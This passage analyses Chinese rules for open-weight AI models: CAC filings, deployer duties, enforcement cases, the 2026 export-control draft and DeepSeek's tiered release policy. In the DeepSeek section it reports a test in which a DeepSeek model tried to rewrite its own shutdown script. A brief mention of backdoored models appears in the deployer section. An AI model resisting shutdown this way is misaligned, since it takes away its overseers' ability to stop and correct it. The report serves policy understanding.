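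Breaching a model's licence could also breach Article 7, which requires base models to be lawfully sourced. In the Han Kun note *生成式人工智能 — 开源的力量和挑战（一）*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined Meta's original LLaMA, whose licence barred commercial use and whose weights had leaked. They doubted that copyright protects weights, since an automatic process produces them, but still advised against unauthorised use. Current Chinese releases have less restrictive licences. Alibaba Cloud lists DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.1 under the permissive MIT licence and Kimi K2.6 under a modified version of it.

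### Why a developer might file anyway

The filed-model rule affects developers even if publishing weights doesn't require a filing. If DeepSeek had never filed, no Chinese app could register by relying on its models. Each app would have to complete the full filing, and under TC260-003 it couldn't use DeepSeek's models for a public service at all. A developer that wants Chinese companies to build on its model therefore has a commercial reason to complete a filing with the CAC.

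The incentive to file is probably strongest for a developer that publishes weights and runs no service, since one that sells public API access already has to file. It also depends on whether self-hosters can register instead of filing in full. If they can, one filing by the developer spares all of them a security assessment report. If they can't, the developer's filing helps them mainly as evidence of how the developer trained the model. A weights-only developer would also need a service to file, because filings with the CAC cover services. The effort may not be worthwhile for a laboratory whose users are mostly researchers or foreign companies.

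### What the deployer carries

A deployer that offers a public service does nearly all the continuing compliance work. Under the national standard, it must screen what users type and publish a rule for suspending those who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful material. It must also have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and a complaints channel with set deadlines. The standard also requires regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs can trigger. These checks are difficult for a deployer that has downloaded a model and knows little about its training.

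The deployer is also responsible for its users' data. As Li and Xu explain, the Interim Measures prohibit it from collecting unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keeping inputs that can identify the user, or unlawfully sharing inputs with others. If it trains on what users type, the standard requires an easy way to opt out. If the opt-out is a menu option, users must be able to reach it from the main screen within four clicks.

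Since September 2025 providers have had to label generated content with both a notice that people can see or hear and metadata inside the file. Sabio adds that the labels must survive downloading and export, and that an app's operator can't assume the model provider's labelling will satisfy the operator's own duties. Downloaded weights don't come with a labelling system, so a self-hoster has to build one. A self-hoster that completes its own filing would presumably have to display the model's name with its own filing number, not the developer's.

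The Interim Measures don't divide duties between developer and deployer, so for API customers a contract sets out some of them. Under DeepSeek's platform agreement, as Li and Xu summarise it, businesses using the API are legally responsible for handling their users' data. DeepSeek still runs the model, so it can correct a fault for every customer at once. When a deployer downloads the weights, the developer remains responsible for its own services, for its training practices so far as the Interim Measures apply to it, and possibly for an algorithm filing as a technical supporter. Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard clearly obliges it to repair other people's copies or to warn them of a fault.

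A self-hoster that has managed to register must still correct the problem if its model produces illegal content. The standard lists targeted fine-tuning as a way to do so, but that could force the self-hoster to make a full filing, because fine-tuning changes the weights and, in Sabio's view, changing the weights requires one.

### Enforcement and the Ultraman case

The clearest enforcement examples come from Chongqing in the first half of 2024. Li and Xu report that the city's internet regulator found two websites, 灵象智问AI and 重庆哨兵拓展迷, offering generative AI services without a security assessment or filing. It summoned the operators and ordered them to stop immediately. It gave a similar order to a small studio in Nanchuan district that was offering ChatGPT. Li and Xu mention no fines, and they don't identify the models behind the two websites.

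App stores have also enforced the rules. Xie and Zhao report that a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services in July 2023, telling developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China. The CAC's 2026 campaign against irregularities in AI applications targeted missing filings and registrations, according to Sabio, who names no companies. None of these accounts identifies a deployer that the authorities penalised for self-hosting open weights without filing, so they provide no test case for the disputed row of the table.

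The courts have gone further on copyright. In the Ultraman case, the Japanese superhero's rights owner sued a Hangzhou platform that ran on Stable Diffusion. The owner claimed direct infringement, arguing that the platform itself had put infringing images and models online.

Li and Xu recount that the court rejected that claim because the platform had not taken part in its users' uploading and sharing of the pictures and had no common intention with them. But the court regarded a generative AI service as a new type of network service, whose provider both produces content and manages a platform. It found that this platform had failed to take reasonable care, and held it liable for assisting its users' infringement.

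The judgment concerned the deployer, not the developer of Stable Diffusion. Just Security expects stricter treatment of companies that modify open models for commercial use. A company that self-hosts an unmodified model and charges for it would meet the commercial-use condition but not the modification condition.

Filing might not have helped the platform much, since the court was concerned with what the platform did about infringing pictures. The Guangzhou Internet Court linked copyright liability more closely to the AI rules in a separate case described by Xinmin Weekly (2025). It found that an AI platform had breached the Interim Measures and the deep synthesis rules by failing to take reasonable care, and ordered the platform to prevent further infringing images and pay 10,000 yuan.

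## Other controls on releasing weights

A developer that doesn't need a CAC filing may still have to notify the Ministry of Commerce before it publishes a powerful model. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control catalogue. Companies must register exports of those technologies from that date until the revised catalogue takes effect. The draft changes were open for comment until 15 November, and the announcement set no date for a final version.

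### What the draft catalogue covers

CSET's translation of the previous edition, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (MOFCOM and MOST, 2025), explains that the catalogue has one part for prohibited technologies and one for restricted technologies. Companies may not export prohibited technologies at all, and must go through a review and get a licence to export restricted ones.

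The 23 AI technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data", according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). It would restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. China's data security law treats important data as less sensitive than core data.

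Other large models fall under the restrictions if they meet any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations of computation, at least 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. Rong Zhihui (2026) lists all three in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine 南风窗. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports the 2-trillion-parameter threshold.

These conditions do not cover most open releases. In early December Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to a headline listed with TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Judging by its name, the model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token, or word fragment. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so Alibaba would have needed about 5,600 trillion tokens to reach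 10^26 operations, roughly a hundred times what recent models typically use.

However, Rong puts the flagship models Kimi K3 from Moonshot, Qwen3.8-Max from Alibaba and ERNIE 5.0 from Baidu above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's flagship, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion, but Rong counts it among the global top ten, which would be enough. The ranking condition is the hardest to apply in advance, since a developer can't be sure before release where a model will rank. Rong doesn't name the ranking that officials would use.

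The draft also restricts some agent technology, which could affect developers that publish tools alongside their weights. Rong's list includes planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of them. It also includes systems that can choose among 200 or more outside tools with at least 90% accuracy. It isn't clear whether a general model is covered if it meets these thresholds only after someone else has built an agent around it.

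### Whether an upload needs export registration

Under the announcement, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses the technology for use abroad. It must also register if the technology's owner or actual controller is about to become a foreign entity, and in any other situation the commerce ministry specifies. The requirement also covers exports that have begun but are not complete. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson's Q&A published by CCTV News (2026).

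Although the announcement doesn't list publishing weights as a trigger, a developer that publishes them under the MIT licence gives everyone, including people abroad, permission to use the model, which looks a lot like licensing a technology for foreign use. However, China's regulation on technology imports and exports, one of the announcement's legal bases, defines an export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a free upload is not obviously any of those. The registration form is also an awkward fit, since it has fields for the recipient, the destination and the expected value of the export.

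The ministry nevertheless seems to regard open releases as exports. In the question-and-answer session, the spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the AI exports that would qualify for an automatic licence, which would let companies export almost as soon as they report.

The announcement excludes technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open source, academic papers or similar means. Rong concludes that the new rules will not really restrict DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, while the exclusion doesn't cover ERNIE 5.0, a closed model. A developer might argue that the exclusion also covers any new model, because the model enters the public domain the moment it goes online. The automatic licence would then apply to almost nothing. According to Caixin's summary, models that are already open fall outside the controls, while future open-source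 releases can get automatic permission.

The exclusion presumably covers only what the developer has published, so unpublished training code and data-processing methods could still be listed technology. This matters most when a foreign buyer wants to acquire the developer. Rong links the new controls to Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent whose makers moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal. A laboratory that had published all its weights would probably still have to register before a similar sale if it held other listed technology.

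A developer should probably register before publishing new weights above one of the thresholds. The case for registering is stronger than the case for a CAC filing, because the export rules cover the transfer of technology even when no service is provided.

### The DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations

Two companies seem to have registered within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports the post and adds that neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. The article doesn't identify the models or say whether the registrations cover later versions.

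If the account is right, registration may work more like a permission than the announcement suggests, since it would be odd for a company to "obtain" rights just by submitting a form. The announcement asks companies for information and mentions no approval or waiting period, and the spokesperson said its purposes were to learn about demand for exports, improve management and guard against risk. Perhaps the account exaggerated what is only an acknowledgement. But the CAC's filing procedure also became more demanding in practice than its legal text, so it would be unwise for a developer to assume that it can publish as soon as it submits the form.

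Yuyuan Tantian also distinguished between exporting a model and offering access to it online, as the ministry's spokesperson had. The table shows how the spokesperson's answers would apply to a restricted model once the catalogue is in force.

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, web page or online software service | Not a technology export |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | Not a technology export |
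| By downloading weights that are already public | Excluded |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| From a copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| From a private copy installed on a customer's servers abroad | Export that needs a licence |

A developer that installs a private copy for one foreign bank therefore faces a stricter procedure than one that releases the same weights to everybody. If the only aim were to stop the technology from spreading, public releases would face the stricter procedure. The spokesperson explained that China wants to support an open-source ecosystem for AI. Private deployment may also involve engineers and know-how that a public download doesn't include, although the spokesperson didn't make that argument.

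### Ethics review during research

Ethics review can affect a model long before its developer considers exporting it. The Interim Measures exclude developers that offer no service to the mainland public, but the 2026 ethics review rules for AI cover research and development. A laboratory that trains a model but offers no public service can therefore still need a review.

Since December 2023, general rules on science and technology ethics have required organisations whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas to set up an ethics committee. Outside experts must also re-examine the committee's conclusions for some projects, including the development of algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes. This wording resembles the public-opinion test for CAC filings, but it applies to developing the model, so running no service does not exempt a developer that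 only publishes weights.

The review concerns a research project, so it isn't a licence to publish. Presumably, a committee could still ask how the team plans to release the model and could attach conditions to its approval. This would leave much of the decision to the developer's own institution.

### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek has given its ethics committee an explicit role in releasing weights. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy, which ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes. Hosted services and open weights now need separate approvals, so the company may decide that a model is safe enough for its website and API and still not release the weights.

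DeepSeek compares each candidate with the strongest model that anyone can already download and with the leading closed models, which are available only through an API or similar service. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Zhao Pengchao (2026) notes in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a Beijing News report, that a model's overall ranking doesn't decide its tier. An otherwise unremarkable model could therefore face the strictest conditions if it is unusually good at hacking.

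A model in the lowest tier, L1, is weaker than the best open model in the risk area concerned. DeepSeek can release an L1 model's weights after its ordinary safety assessment. An L2 model matches or beats the best open model but falls short of the closed frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close an L2 model comes to the red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval. An L3 model has reached the closed frontier. DeepSeek can publish an L3 model's weights only if it has documented a sufficient safety margin below the red lines and the committee approves.

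According to Zhao, the evaluators ask in each area what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. For open weights, they repeat the tests without the service's protections, which don't come with the download. These protections can make a large difference. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. According to ChinaTechNews, the rate was 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. For someone running downloaded weights, the rate would be closer to 40% unless they added their own protections.

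Comparing a model with existing open models is a reasonable way to judge how much danger its release would add. People who want help with a cyberattack gain little from a new model if they can already download a better one. But if a less careful developer publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's next candidate may drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. The red lines limit this effect only for the higher tiers. Conversely, whenever DeepSeek has the best open model in a risk area, any successor at least as capable there will need the committee's approval.

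The policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Yicai's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, legal, policy and product, and invites outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate models to be independent of those who manage releases. But DeepSeek still decides whether to release its own product, and Yicai questions how strictly companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

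Unlike the CAC's procedure, the policy requires tests before the weights go online. The tests also have a different focus from the CAC's security assessment, which is largely about illegal and harmful content.

### Whether Beijing will restrict open weights

Several observers expected the government to go further than it has. *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), a TechRepublic article citing the Financial Times, reported in July 2026 that the commerce ministry was consulting leading companies about tighter controls. The article warned that such controls could limit how Chinese technology reaches users worldwide. Meinhardt and colleagues had already cautioned that support for open models might not last. Webster, writing before the October announcement, thought that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control.

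Those who expected restrictions were right that the state would extend its controls to powerful models, and the October measures let it intervene before a release. Rong sees them as the start of a phase in which technological sovereignty comes first. But the draft gives open-sourcing some of its lightest treatment, and companies may have contributed to this. Two lawyers from the firm Dacheng who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that some of the AI controls had changed after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

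Webster's view fits this record better. The ministries created a control over new open releases and, almost at the same time, promised to approve them nearly automatically. They could tighten this control without creating a new one. The commerce ministry can already add to the situations that require registration by issuing a notice, and a later catalogue could withdraw the automatic licence. The spokesperson also justified the controls by the danger that AI technology could get out of control or spread improperly, a concern that applies more strongly to weights that nobody can recall than to an API.

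Alibaba's December release provides little evidence of how the ministries will use this power, because a 35-billion-parameter model is far below the thresholds. A new open model with more than 2 trillion parameters would be a much better test. But even if a company withheld that model's weights, the decision might not have come from the government, since an internal body such as DeepSeek's ethics committee could have refused first.
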